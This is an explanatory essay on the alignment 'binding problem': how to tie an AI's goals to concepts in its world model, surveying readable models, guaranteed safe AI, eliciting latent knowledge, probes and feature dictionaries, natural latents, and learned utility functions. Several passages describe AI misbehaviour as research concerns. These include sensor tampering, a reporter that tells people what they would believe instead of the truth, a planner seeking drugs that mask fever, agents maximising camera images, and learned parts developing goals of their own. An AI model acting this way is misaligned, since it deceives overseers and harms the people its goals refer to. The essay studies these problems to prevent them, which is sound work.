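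Wentworth replied that a general way to find correspondences between models probably exists, as long as it can report failure. If asked to find ghosts in a model that has none, it should return an error rather than the nearest match. He expects such errors to be fairly rare in practice, and agrees with Demski that there is no obviously correct way to handle them. Some later mathematics supports part of his view. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) prove that, under certain conditions, one model's latent variable must be computable from another's. Their standard example is the temperature of a gas, so de Blanc's original case may be one of the easier ones. But not every situation contains a variable that meets the conditions, and Levine describes the result as only a first answer to whether models that predict equally well must translate into one another.

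Demski also wants a system that fails gracefully when no good translation exists. De Blanc's method doesn't, because it always returns the best map it has found, however bad that is. Designers could have it stop whenever the total penalty is too high, but this wouldn't reliably catch the problem with the third cell, where the map is confident. To catch it, a program would have to search for other simple readings of the goal that agree in the old model and disagree in the new one, such as "two steps from the left" and "one step from the right". If it found any, the agent could ask its designers which one they meant. But *Ontology identification* points out that if the agent's instructions define its programmers in terms of atoms, the agent may not be able to find them in the new model either.

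Demski suggests that an AI should use whatever models people believe track the things they care about. He applies this to depression, supposing that the AI's more detailed model has no variable that matches the word. Falling back on the cruder human model would waste what the AI knows, and aiming to convince people that depression is gone would be worse. Demski compares the AI to a psychiatrist who has won a Nobel prize for a new theory of depression. Patients could reasonably trust the psychiatrist's judgement of how depressed they are over their own. People need to believe that the AI's estimate tracks depression itself, rather than their opinion of it.

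This account of when to trust a translation is plausible, but it makes an explicit utility function harder to write, because the function would need to refer both to depression and to what people would accept as a better model of it.

In an earlier essay, *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, Demski questions whether utility has to be a function of complete physical worlds. An agent could attach values directly to events, such as John Smith being healthy. The values would only have to be consistent, meaning that an event's value equals the average value of the ways it could come about, weighted by their probabilities. The agent could then value tables and people as directly as quarks, and a change in fundamental physics need not change those values. Kosoy, who reviewed the essay, agrees that the usual view has a real problem with changes of ontology, but thinks this alternative only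 hints at a solution. Someone would still have to specify the language in which the agent describes events, and how its observations should change the events' values. She also points to her own theory, which handles changes of ontology and keeps the utility function, but restricts what that function can be.

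## Could the world model be built so that people can read it?

Some researchers attribute the binding problem to opaque world models rather than to explicit goals. If people could read an agent's world model as easily as a chess programmer can read the model in a chess program, they could write the utility function in the model's own terms, without having to search a trained network for something that behaves like the concept "healthy".

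The most direct way to get such a model is to write it by hand. Engineers do this for aircraft controllers and epidemic simulators, where they know which quantities matter. The best-known attempt to do it for everyday knowledge is Cyc, which Douglas Lenat began in 1984. Its staff spent decades entering millions of statements in a logical language, such as that trees are plants and that plants eventually die, but Cyc never gained the breadth of systems that learn from text. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) warn that engineers may be unable to write accurate models by hand for AI systems that deal directly with people, the economy or ecosystems. More recent proposals let the agent learn most of its model but restrict the model's form.

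### Fixing the basic categories in advance

The forum writer tailcalled suggests an "ontological lock", in which designers would force the agent to represent the world as things located in three-dimensional space, and the agent would learn which things exist and how they behave. Ordinary code could then look up in the model what is at a given place. tailcalled prefers this to training a second network to translate between human concepts and the model, because that network might fail in unfamiliar situations.

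If the goal were to count grains of sand, a hand-written physics simulation would probably contain a list of the grains that a program could count. A learned model has no such list. tailcalled suggests building in the symmetries of space and time, so that the model must apply the same laws in every place, at every moment and in every direction. This rules out most possible architectures. In those that remain, designers could examine the part of the model that describes a beach and work out which variables stand for sand.

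Another commenter objected that the designers' own beliefs about sand might be wrong. tailcalled agreed that bad assumptions would give bad results. He recommended making the assumptions as weak as possible and building systems that fail early and accept correction. Nobody has tried the scheme, and tailcalled conceded that simulating the world from its smallest parts would take far too much computation.

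The lock would help with a familiar failure, in which an agent that learns "happiness" from examples may confuse happy people with pictures of happy people and fill the world with pictures. A model that has to place everything in space represents a photograph as a flat sheet of paper, so a utility function can easily exclude it. But the same precision can exclude too much, since the model would probably not count a person simulated on a computer as a person unless the designers had provided for it.

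Byrnes doubts that localised objects are a promising place to start, because people care about things like honesty, daytime and the efficiency of solar cells. Efficiency is fairly easy to handle, because the agent can pick out a solar panel in its model and predict how much power it would deliver under standard sunlight. A panel of two square metres under 1,000 watts per square metre receives 2,000 watts, so if it would deliver 400 watts, its efficiency is 20%. The utility function can use that number even while the panel is in a dark warehouse.

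Daytime has no single location, but Wentworth thinks it can be defined as the information shared by light readings outside a house and outside an office, which rise and fall together. This may well be right, but it replaces the simple scheme of objects in places with a search for shared information. Honesty is even harder to define because it depends on what the speaker believes, and tailcalled accepts that people may be unable to define it precisely.

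These gaps matter because safety depends heavily on the things that fit the scheme worst. *AI and World Models* (2026) argues that the model in a reliable AI system has to cover the social and mental worlds as well as the physical one. It also argues that engineers must build the model with symbolic AI or conventional software, because they could not otherwise prove that it has useful properties. Nobody has shown how to build a model that meets both requirements.

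A less demanding option is to make only part of the model readable. *Generative Interpretability via Scalable Neuro-Symbolic Models* (2026) argues that making a language model readable throughout reduces its capacity to represent knowledge. It proposes readable checkpoints instead, with the rest of the network free to store information efficiently. This might suit a utility function, which needs only a few variables. But someone who reads a checkpoint for "health" still depends on the unreadable part of the network to compute its value correctly.

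### Stating the goal in physics

Designers could also use physics as the fixed ontology, as diamond-maximiser proposals do. Caspar Oesterheld's much more ambitious proposal is a formal version of preference utilitarianism, the view that what matters is how far individuals get what they want. His world is a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change according to fixed local rules. His formula estimates the probability that a given arrangement of cells is an agent with a given utility function. It then adds up how well the history of the world satisfies each utility function, weighted by its probability.

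This is an elegant answer to the binding problem because nobody has to find "John Smith" or "healthy" in the model. If the world contains John Smith and he wants to be well, the sum includes his wish. But the calculation is enormous. Even if agents were always rectangular, the formula would have to compare each of the 3,025 rectangular blocks in a ten-by-ten grid with every possible utility function at every moment. A grid fine enough to represent John Smith's atoms would have vastly more blocks. Oesterheld does not present the formula as ready to use. A practical version would need shortcuts, probably learned concepts, for recognising agents and working out what they want. Even people who could read the formula would have little idea what it recommended.

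Dalrymple and colleagues consider a less demanding use of physics, in which the agent plans with a coarse model that someone has proved to be a "sound abstraction" of physical law. The coarse model is sound if it allows everything the detailed physics could do. For a tank of water, the detailed model tracks every molecule, while the coarse one might contain only the temperature and a rule that it rises by one to three degrees a minute when the heater is on. If no possible motion of the molecules breaks that rule, a controller that is safe across the whole range is also safe in the detailed model. The rule resembles Kosoy's vague model, except that someone has to prove that physics stays within the range.

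Dalrymple and colleagues suggest building such models in layers, just as scientists describe a fluid in terms of molecules and molecules in terms of atoms. They expect this to require an immense amount of computation. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes sound abstractions of physical laws as still "challenging to construct".

The physics might also be wrong, and an agent that cannot revise it can end up like the imaginary AIXI that believed only in classical atoms. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that current theories appear completely accurate in some conditions, and that effects such as quantum gravity seem irrelevant to today's AI. Designers could require the system to stay within those conditions. This answer is reasonable for a delivery drone, but less so for an AI that runs novel physics experiments.

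But even a perfect model of physics would leave out much of what a safe agent needs to know. Whether a molecule is poisonous depends on what human cells are like, which nobody can deduce from physical laws alone. The agent would have to learn about human cells from data, even for a goal as simple as not poisoning John Smith.

### Writing the model as a program

A readable computer program doesn't have to describe everything as objects or atoms, since a programmer can define a variable for a promise or a debt. Language models can now write such programs while an agent explores. *OPINE-World* (Courtis, Li and Sanner, 2026) presents a system that does this for ARC-AGI-3, a set of small video games that come without instructions. The player sees only a grid of coloured cells and has to discover what the objects are, what each action does and how to win. Later levels add new objects and rules.

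In one of these games, clicking a tile changes it to the next colour in a fixed sequence. Nearby squares show which colour each tile should be, and the player completes the level when every tile matches. On some levels, a click also changes neighbouring tiles.

OPINE-World learns such a game in a cycle:

1. A Python program turns the picture into a list of objects with properties such as position and colour.
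2. A language model writes down guesses about how the objects behave, including guesses too vague to program.
3. It turns the firmer guesses into two Python functions. One predicts the next state after an action, and the other predicts the reward.
4. The system runs both functions on everything it has seen so far. If a prediction is wrong, the language model revises the code.
5. A planner uses the corrected program to search for a route to the reward, or the agent tries something whose effect is still unclear. If a prediction fails on the way, the agent drops the plan and the cycle starts again.

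The reward function for the tile game applies a click, then returns 1 if every answer cell has its required colour and 0 otherwise. Its code is readable to anyone who knows a little Python, and it has the same form as Hibbard's function for John Smith's health.

The system can also add to its own ontology. It counts what each action does to each type of object. Suppose "move right" moves the player six times out of ten and does nothing the other four times. The games contain no randomness, so the mixed result suggests that the model is missing a property. The language model can then add one with a name that people can understand, such as "wall on the right". In this example, there was no wall the six times the player moved and a wall the four times it didn't, so the new property explains the mixed result.

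With GPT-5.5, OPINE-World completed 21 of the 25 public games and scored 84.3% on a measure of how efficiently it used its actions compared with people. GPT-5.5 alone scored 0.5%. With Claude Opus 4.8, the system completed 20 games and scored 78.4%, while Opus 4.8 alone scored 1.5%. A readable model therefore doesn't have to make a system less capable, at least in a small world with fixed rules. Courtis and colleagues did not include purely black-box systems in the comparison, so an equally elaborate opaque system might do better. The code also lacked some useful information. In a test on five games, the system needed more actions and more rounds of programming per level when it could not keep its written notes.

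Most of the checking is automatic. The system tests the code against the record and sometimes uses a separate language-model critic to look for faults such as numbers that fit only one layout. Neither check guarantees that the code is right in situations the agent has not met. When Courtis and colleagues removed the part that directs exploration towards uncertain effects, the score with Claude fell to 58.2%. In nine games where this changed how many levels the agent completed, the full system discovered 920 distinct effects and the reduced one only 449. Both wrote code that covered nearly all the effects they had seen, so the reduced system failed mainly because it never came across rules it needed. In medicine, such a rule might be that a drug harms pregnant women.

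OPINE-World's reward function is a guess at the game's goal, but a person could replace it with a goal of their own, such as "return 1 when every answer cell is red", and give that to a planner. They would have to read the program first, because the language model invents the category "answer cell" during play and might divide up the screen differently in another run. If the agent later deletes the category, the utility function stops with an error, and someone can repair it. But if the agent keeps the name and changes which cells it covers, the function keeps running with a different meaning.

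### How far do games resemble the open world?

These games are much closer to chess than to John Smith's bedroom, with a small grid, a limited set of actions, no chance events and a clear signal of success. OPINE-World would treat a drug that cures six patients in ten as a rule with a missing condition, even if chance decided which patients recovered. Courtis and colleagues say that random or continuous worlds would require significant extensions. Some knowledge may also be very hard to write as code. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* gives the example of a physicist who can program a method for steering a rocket, but not the method they use to recognise their mother.

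*Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (Djaffal, Jamal and colleagues, 2026) tested programs of this kind beyond simple games. The researchers gave five language models written descriptions of situations and asked for formal models that specify who is involved, what each party can do and what might follow. For nine simple games, the researchers wrote reference models by hand. Of the 135 models generated, 134 passed a check that they would run and were internally consistent, but only 28 matched the reference exactly. The language models usually erred by adding things that were not in the description. For example, in one game with two permitted bids, Claude Opus 5 invented others and produced a model with 101 states.

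In open-ended situations, such as decisions about scarce resources, four of the five language models made the opposite error and left too much out. At least three quarters of what they included matched the reference, but they reproduced only 21% to 38% of it. In another scenario, a robot is arranging seats for a corporate dinner in Riyadh. The host company wants men and women to share tables, but a staff member says the venue prefers to separate them. From the same description, Qwen 3.8 wrote a world model with five possible end states and GPT-5.6 Sol wrote one with two, and a utility function can't distinguish between outcomes that the world model has merged.

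The scores probably exaggerate the errors, because the comparison penalises reasonable differences in how finely a model divides up a situation. The language models also couldn't test their code against experience, which OPINE-World can do. But an agent that has to decide about a patient or a dinner often can't run such tests first. Djaffal and colleagues found that nearly all the models that ran also passed simple automatic checklists, so somebody has to compare each model with the situation it describes. They have designed a human review but not yet carried it out.

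### Models that experts can audit

Dalrymple and colleagues make this checking a formal part of what they call guaranteed safe AI. The world model predicts the effects of the AI's outputs, and a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves that the AI meets the specification according to the model, or puts a limit on the probability that it doesn't. Unlike many utility functions, a safety specification can be satisfied completely, and the system then has no reason to push further. But the specification needs binding just as much, since "no patient comes to harm" refers to patients and harm, and both have to be identified in the world model.

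"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" ranks world models by how much safety each kind would provide. A black-box simulator comes near the bottom. Learned causal models that people can test against existing science rank higher, followed by models that human experts have fully audited and then by sound abstractions of physics. The paper suggests that language models could write the causal models as programs, which would spare the experts most of the work. One specification it describes uses readable logic at the top level and unexplained neural networks to determine which physical states are instances of a human concept. An auditor could read a rule such as "never harm a patient" but could not interpret the network that determines what counts as harm.

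Human behaviour is especially difficult to model, and Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can do it both readably and very accurately. They propose listing what a person might do, without probabilities, and requiring the AI to be safe in every case. For example, a car's model might include two possibilities for a pedestrian at the kerb, staying there or stepping out. Anyone can understand that model, but the car will have to slow down for every pedestrian at the kerb, even those who don't intend to cross.

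A guarantee also weakens as errors in the model accumulate. If the model has a probability of at most ε of being wrong at each step, a system that is provably safe in the model is safe in the world for n steps with probability at least

(1 − ε)^n

If the chance of error at each step is 1 in 1,000, the guaranteed chance of completing 1,000 steps without an error is only about 37%. Raising it to 99% would require a chance of error of about 1 in 100,000 per step.

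Critics object that the world may be too complex for any model to be accurate enough. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that an AI could threaten humanity only if it could carry out complicated plans reliably, and that if such an AI is possible, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible too. This is a good argument that accurate models can exist, but it doesn't establish that people could read them, because the dangerous AI might be using an opaque one.

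Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has tested some of these ideas in a £59 million programme that Dalrymple originally led. The programme aimed to show AI doing valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. Its leaders hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should operate only through a "gatekeeper", a system that verifies the AI's safety.

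The programme has since narrowed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that it stopped selecting a team to develop specialised AI for the work because general AI systems were improving so fast that they would probably soon have many of the necessary abilities anyway. In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan of May 2026, current programme director Ammann moves the £18 million set aside for that work to tools for modelling and verification, and judges that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page lists eight new cybersecurity projects, with total funding of £22 million, and confirms that a planned second round of projects on physical systems will not go ahead.

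Cybersecurity suits the method because the model has to describe software, which people wrote. A program's code largely determines what the program does, much as the rules of chess determine what can happen in a game. In an earlier American project, formally verified software resisted sustained attacks by testers, including software on a manned helicopter.

Ammann still hopes to extend the tools to power grids, clinical trials, epidemics and the climate. For scientific models, she expects verifiers may have to check for consistency instead of correctness. A consistent model of an epidemic can still be wrong about the disease. Such models also take a lot of human knowledge to build. While modelling pharmaceutical supply chains, one team in the programme interviewed more than 80 people who work in them.

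Under the current plan, AI agents would write most of the models and proofs, and a small trusted program would check the proofs. People would concentrate on the specifications and the assumptions behind them, using tools that flag unusual cases and hidden assumptions. A proof checker cannot verify that "patient" in a specification covers everyone the hospital treats. Someone who knows the hospital has to notice if the model has left out the people in the waiting room. Omissions like this were the more common fault in Djaffal and colleagues' open-ended cases.

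## Can the right concept be found inside a learned model?

Designers who can't read a world model can still train it and then search it for the concept they want. For John Smith's health, they would look for a function h of the model's internal state that returns the 1 or 0 Hibbard's goal requires. The utility function would then be U = h, and the only difficulty would be finding h.

### A model without labels

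Even an agent without a separate world model must have learned one if it is competent at enough different goals. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove this for an agent that sees the complete state of its environment and accepts goals of up to n steps, such as reaching one state and then another. Suppose its chance of achieving any such goal is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Its choices alone then determine the probability P that an action leads from one state to another, with an error of at most

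√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

If P is 0.5 and the agent handles goals of 51 steps perfectly (δ = 0), the error is at most 0.1. For goals of 5,001 steps, it is at most 0.01.

The method gives the agent either-or goals. For example, an experimenter might let a robot choose between two goals: a sticky door opens at most 30 times in 100 pushes, or it opens more than 30 times. A competent robot picks the more likely one. The experimenter learns roughly how often the door opens by moving the threshold until the robot's choice changes. Agents that pursue only immediate results are an exception, because they can act optimally without having learned these probabilities.

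Richens and colleagues consider this good news for safety, because people can extract a more accurate model from a black-box agent as the agent becomes more capable. But the extracted model has only the labels the experimenter supplied. The method starts from a known list of states and returns a table, which might show that action 3 leads from state 7 to state 12 with probability 0.8. The table doesn't show that John Smith has recovered in state 12. If designers could already recognise the states in which he has recovered, they wouldn't have a binding problem.

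The theorem also doesn't cover environments with hidden states, where latent variables would matter. Levine asks whose latent variables an extracted model would use, since an alien mind might divide the world into concepts that we can't express.

### Training a detector on labelled examples

An obvious way to add labels is to have people supply them, and Byrnes sketches how this might work for "human flourishing". An AI builds its world model by watching many YouTube videos. People mark the seconds that show good examples of human flourishing and those in which someone says "human flourishing". These marks are used to train a circuit that takes the world model's activity as input, much like the Thought Assessors he believes the brain contains. The circuit should end up responding most strongly to the model's concept of human flourishing, if there is one, and somewhat to related concepts such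 as happiness and wisdom. The AI then receives reward in proportion to the circuit's response to each of its thoughts.

Byrnes calls this a lousy method that has more than zero chance of working. Designers who preferred an explicit utility function could use the circuit's output as the function's input. The circuit would have an advantage over a person judging pictures of possible worlds, because it reads the model's internal state, which may contain facts that no picture shows. But the labels still come from people who saw only the video. Another forum user objected that once the AI grew more capable, nobody could tell whether the circuit had generalised wrongly.

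### Two detectors that fit the same labels

Christiano and colleagues turned this worry into a research problem they call eliciting latent knowledge. In their example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. One network, the predictor, takes a plan and predicts what the camera will show. If a plan involves tampering with the camera, the predictor can predict the later images correctly only if something inside it represents the tampering. A second network, the reporter, reads the predictor's internal activity and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal.

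People train the reporter on situations simple enough that they can be confident of the answers, including some that involve clumsy tampering. They hope it will also answer correctly about plans too complicated for anyone to follow. This matters because Christiano and colleagues think that correct answers to even quite narrow questions may be enough to define an acceptable utility function for a very powerful AI.

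But at least two reporters would pass the training. One translates what the predictor has inferred into human language. The other works out what a person watching the video would believe and gives that as its answer.

Suppose nurses correctly label 10,000 clear-cut video clips of John Smith as "healthy" or "ill". A detector that reads the model's variable for infection and one that predicts the nurses' verdict would both match every label. They differ only when the nurses would be wrong, for example if a drug hides John's fever while the infection spreads. If the nurses also mislabelled some clips, training would favour the second detector, just as the overlooked killings favoured the wrong rule in Wentworth's example. A planner that uses the second detector has an incentive to look for drugs that hide fevers.

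Designers could install more cameras or train the nurses better. Christiano and colleagues support independent sensors, but they don't want safety to depend on having more sensors than the AI can fool. They also consider collecting richer data and altering the training to favour the honest reporter. They alternate between a "builder", who proposes a strategy, and a "breaker", who only has to describe one possible world where it fails, and they find such a case for each strategy.

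This is a worst-case standard, so a counterexample doesn't show that a real network would learn to imitate the nurses. Christiano and colleagues find it plausible that direct translation is the most natural way for a reporter to answer, because the predictor has already computed what is happening in the scene. This seems most likely while the model's concepts resemble ours. As the two diverge, translation becomes more complicated, but predicting a nurse's opinion stays about as hard.

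### Probes and feature dictionaries

Interpretability researchers try to understand a network by examining its internal activity. Their simplest tool is the linear probe, which multiplies each number in one layer by a weight, adds the results and compares the total with a threshold. Researchers fit the weights to labelled examples, so a probe for "healthy" has the same trouble with nurses. It also has a separate problem with unfamiliar situations.

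That problem comes from the way networks seem to store concepts. A layer often represents more concepts than it has numbers, by giving each concept a direction and adding the directions of the few that apply. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with a million concepts, of which 100 apply at any moment. In theory, a method that solves each case separately can identify the 100 from a layer of about 920 numbers, while a linear probe needs about 20,000, far more than the roughly 4,096 in a layer of a typical language model.

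A probe can still do well on cases like those in its training by exploiting which concepts usually occur together. Barin-Pacela and colleagues trained probes on data in which a first concept appeared with a second, and the second with a third, then tested them on the first and third together. A probe that was perfect in training could fail this test. This weakness matters a great deal for a utility function, because a planner is likely to propose new combinations of familiar things.

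A feature dictionary does without labels at first. The usual kind, the sparse autoencoder, is a small network that learns a long list of directions and tries to rebuild each pattern of activity from only a few of them:

x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …

Here x is the activity, each d is a direction in the dictionary, and nearly all the z values are zero. Researchers look at the inputs that make each z large and name the feature. If a feature responded to illness, a utility function could use it.

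Recent tests give reasons to distrust such names. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) made artificial data from 3,200 known features, stored as directions in lists of 100 numbers. In the more realistic version, with both common and rare features, all four types of dictionary reproduced about 71% of the variation in the data. Three of them found only 7–9% of the true features, and the best found 43%. Almost all the features found were common, but a safety-minded designer may care most about rare ones, such as signs of poisoning.

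Korznikov and colleagues then trained dictionaries on real language models and compared them with dictionaries whose key parts were random or had to stay close to random. The restricted dictionaries scored nearly as well as the ordinary ones on ease of interpretation (0.87 against 0.90) and on detecting known concepts (0.69 against 0.72), and slightly better on making targeted edits to the model (0.73 against 0.72). A good score on these tests is therefore weak evidence that a dictionary has found the concepts the model uses.

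The features also depend on chance. According to *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), two dictionaries for the language model Llama 3 8B shared 30% of their features, although they differed only in their random starting points. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) likewise finds that a dictionary can work well even if its features are not reproducible. A designer who found a feature for "illness" in one dictionary might not find it in another.

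Even a feature that looks right may cover only part of a concept. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) warns that this can happen with concepts absent from the dictionary's training data. It also compares methods on a set of photographs, where a score of 1 means perfect detection. A simple classifier fitted to labels scored about 0.998, while the best combinations from two types of dictionary scored 0.897 and 0.752. The classifier had the advantage of more help from labels, but the information was clearly present in the network, and the dictionaries did not extract all of it.

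The task may still be possible. When Barin-Pacela and colleagues supplied the correct dictionary, a standard algorithm recovered the concepts almost perfectly, even in new combinations. The learned dictionaries failed because their directions were wrong. But nobody can supply the correct dictionary for a real network, and the methods the researchers tested for learning one got worse as the number of concepts grew.

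Editing the model is a stronger check than matching labels. Goodfire's *the world inside neural networks* describes a small world model that predicts the next picture of a car in a valley. The model's internal codes for the pictures lie along a curve, ordered by the car's position. The researchers test whether the model uses this curve to represent position by moving a code along it and checking where the car appears in the predicted picture.

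A similar edit could help separate John's infection from the nurses' opinion of it. Raising the variable for infection should make the model predict a higher temperature tomorrow. Raising the variable for the nurses' opinion should change what the model predicts they will write on his chart, but not his predicted temperature. This method needs no labels for cases that would fool a nurse, but it does require the model to keep the two variables separate and people to know what each should cause. These requirements are reasonable for an infection but much harder to meet for flourishing.

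### When one model's concept must exist in another

Before searching a model for a concept, designers would like to know that it is there. Wentworth and Lorell prove a result about this for two agents, Alice and Bob, who predict two parts of the world equally well but may use different latent variables. Alice could be a person and Bob an AI. Alice's variable is a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

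- **Mediation:** once you know the variable, neither part of the world gives any further information about the other.
- **Redundancy:** you can work out the variable from either part alone.

Suppose a room at a uniform temperature contains two groups of 1,000 thermometers, and each thermometer has an independent random error, typically about a degree. The average of each group is typically within about 0.03 degrees of the true temperature, so either group is enough to work it out. If you already know the temperature, one group's errors give you no information about the other's. Temperature therefore meets both conditions, to a close approximation. With only one thermometer in each group, redundancy would fail badly, because a single reading can easily be a degree off.

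The theorem is that Alice can be sure of computing her variable from Bob's, whatever variables he uses, if and only if hers is a natural latent. Bob's variables must also satisfy mediation, so they carry everything the two groups of readings have in common. That includes the temperature, so Bob's variables must determine it. For the converse, Bob could use either group's readings alone as his latent variable. Alice's variable has to be computable in both cases, which is the redundancy condition.

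The result also holds approximately. Wentworth and Lorell consider a coin of unknown bias and ask whether heads or tails was more common in the first 1,000 flips. A second 1,000 flips nearly always gives the same answer, so seeing them leaves an average uncertainty of about 0.058 bits about the first answer, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. The theorem then guarantees that knowing the bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits.

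When a concept meets the conditions, the function f needed to solve the pointers problem must exist, but the theorem doesn't show where it is in a network. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that agents who want to communicate still have to find out which words refer to which latents. They find it encouraging that babies learn a word from a handful of examples, since babies must therefore have narrowed down the possible meanings beforehand. If an AI's model had similarly few candidates for "healthy", a modest number of labels might be enough to choose between them, although one of the candidates could be the nurses' opinion.

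John Smith's health doesn't obviously meet the conditions. If the two parts of the world are his appearance and his blood test, an early infection may show in the blood but not in his face, so redundancy fails. His age affects both, even among healthy people, so mediation fails too. Other pairs of observations might work better, and "has a fever" would be an easier concept than "healthy". Wentworth has given at least 85% probability to the claim that the things people care about are natural in roughly this sense, but is less sure about human values themselves. The mathematics is also unfinished. Wentworth and Lorell announced a proof that a looser, probabilistic kind of natural latent always implies the stricter kind, then withdrew it because of a fatal flaw.

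### Do separately trained networks share concepts?

If very different networks learned the same concepts, designers could expect a new model to contain them too. In 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed that networks converge this way as they grow, even when some learn from text and others from images. They called this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, but tests in 2026 support a weaker claim.

In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) repeated the main measurement. For each picture, they found the ten most similar pictures according to an image model. They then found the ten captions most similar to that picture's caption according to a language model, and counted how many items were on both lists. The overlap was 13.5% with 1,024 pictures to choose from, but only 0.8% with 15 million. Pairs of models trained on the same kind of data kept their agreement as the collection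 grew.

The larger collection is a harder test because it offers closer matches. The nearest picture to a photograph of a car may show another car in the same pose, while the nearest caption may describe the same make of car. Koepke and colleagues conclude that image and language models share broad categories but arrange the details differently.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that some popular similarity measures rise with the size of the networks even if the networks have nothing in common. They corrected for this by shuffling the pairs to measure the score expected by chance. The apparent convergence in overall structure then largely disappeared, but networks still tended to agree on which items are near each other. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) also finds more agreement on relations between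 items than on distances.

Language models look more alike when compared with one another, at least in part. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports a similarity of 0.875 in the layers before a model reaches its answer and 0.274 in the layers after, although it uses one of the measures that network size can inflate. *One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) trained a single feature dictionary for four language models, using adapters that convert each model's activity into a common form. Given the same text, two models typically shared about 24 of their 32 active features. A fifth model, not used to train the dictionary, did equally well. One feature responded to words for nationalities in all of the models. The adapters help create this agreement, so it is better evidence that people can learn to translate between models than that the models start out alike.

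Broad agreement between models may not be enough for a utility function. Two models could both separate healthy people from ill people, but classify a man differently when a drug has hidden his fever. The planner's choices will depend on exactly where the boundary lies. Future models may also differ from today's. *an ontology of representations limits of universality* argues that current networks are converging on the human-scale world as human instruments and theories describe it, which gives no assurance about systems that go beyond those instruments and theories.

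### Finding the person instead of the concept

*Finding Goals in the World Model* (Gillen et al., 2022) proposes looking for a person in the model and working out what that person wants. Designers then need to locate only the person, called the "operator", instead of matching "healthy" and every other valued concept separately.

The proposed agent has a planner and a world model trained only to predict observations. While the world model trains, two programs search it for agents and identify which one is the operator, producing a set of guesses about the operator's policy (what they would do in each situation). Another program, the "Utiliscope", turns these into guesses about the operator's utility function, which scores sequences of the world model's latent states. The designers connect the planner only when the guesses are good enough.

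The Utiliscope prefers utility functions that are simple and that the operator seems good at satisfying. For a candidate U, it measures how good the operator is with

g(U) = −log₂ Pr(a random policy does at least as well by U)

and gives the candidate a weight proportional to 2^(g(U) − |U|), where |U| is its length in bits.

Suppose the operator is John Smith, who usually takes his medicine but often forgets on Tuesdays. If one random policy in 1,024 does as well as he does at staying healthy, "stay healthy" has a g of 10. "Stay healthy except on Tuesdays" fits his behaviour better, with a g of 12, but suppose it takes 8 more bits to write. The first candidate then scores 6 bits higher, which makes it 64 times as likely, so the program treats the missed doses as mistakes.

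The answer depends on the language in which the program measures length. If the world model could describe the exception with only 1 extra bit, the second candidate would be twice as likely as the first. Gillen and colleagues themselves warn that a model with an alien ontology could make strange utility functions look simple.

False beliefs cause a related problem. If John takes a useless herbal remedy because he thinks it will cure him, his action achieves the goal "take herbs" much better than the goal "be cured", so the program may conclude that he values the herbs. Levine notes that without further assumptions, nobody can recover both an agent's goal and its model of the world from behaviour alone, because many combinations of goal and model predict the same actions. The proposal therefore needs a good account of what the operator believes. The AI's world model might contain one, but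 someone would have to find it.

Finding an agent in a neural network is hard. In the AXRP interview *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, Wentworth gives the example of the bacterium *E. coli*, which swims towards sugar. Biologists readily describe it as gathering information and making decisions, but they can't derive those descriptions from the equations for its chemistry. Gillen and colleagues likewise didn't know, even in principle, how to identify all the programs running inside a network's world model. Their search might also find chess programs, thermometers or evolution, which can have simpler goals than a person and pursue them more effectively. They tested the idea only on a very small example with a short list of possible goals.

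By the end of the project, Gillen thought the main danger was that learned parts of the system, such as the world model, would develop goals of their own. Even if that didn't happen, the resulting utility function would score the model's latent states, so people could not read it until someone had worked out what those states represent.

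## What is gained and lost if the utility function is learned too?

After trying to write a utility function for a paperclip maximiser, Millidge concluded that capable agents will have to learn theirs. The planner would call a utility model instead of a formula. This model would be a network that developers have trained on examples of situations and their scores. Nobody can read such a function, but *What is ambitious value learning?* still counts it as explicit because it is a distinct part of the AI and the AI maximises it.

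Millidge thinks any agent that plans with a world model will need one, because the futures it imagines come with no reward attached.

He is fairly optimistic about learning the utility function. If the function turned out to be wrong, people could correct it with more data, even after deployment. It might also generalise about as well as the world model, because developers would train the same kind of network in the same way for both. That would make goal misgeneralisation less likely. Finally, he expects that if a planner searches too hard, it will settle on plans that exploit noise in the utility model. The agent would then act incoherently, so the quality of its utility model would limit how effectively it could pursue any goal, including a bad one.

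A commenter agreed that agents should learn their utility functions but rejected this last point. An agent that picks the plan with the highest expected score behaves coherently whatever the function is. If the planner finds situations that the function scores wrongly, the agent will probably keep acting competently but pursue something its designers never intended. For example, the function might come to depend only on camera images. The agent would then have a stable goal, which is to get high-scoring images from its camera.

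*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives mathematical support to this reply. It contrasts a robot that acts at random with one that competently pursues a random goal. The first just falls over, while the second, if it is superintelligent, uses all its abilities to rearrange the world into whatever its untrained utility network scores highly. The paper proves that, under certain conditions, a capable enough agent with a fixed goal about outcomes does much worse than one that knows nothing, unless its designers supply an impractically large amount of information about what people want.

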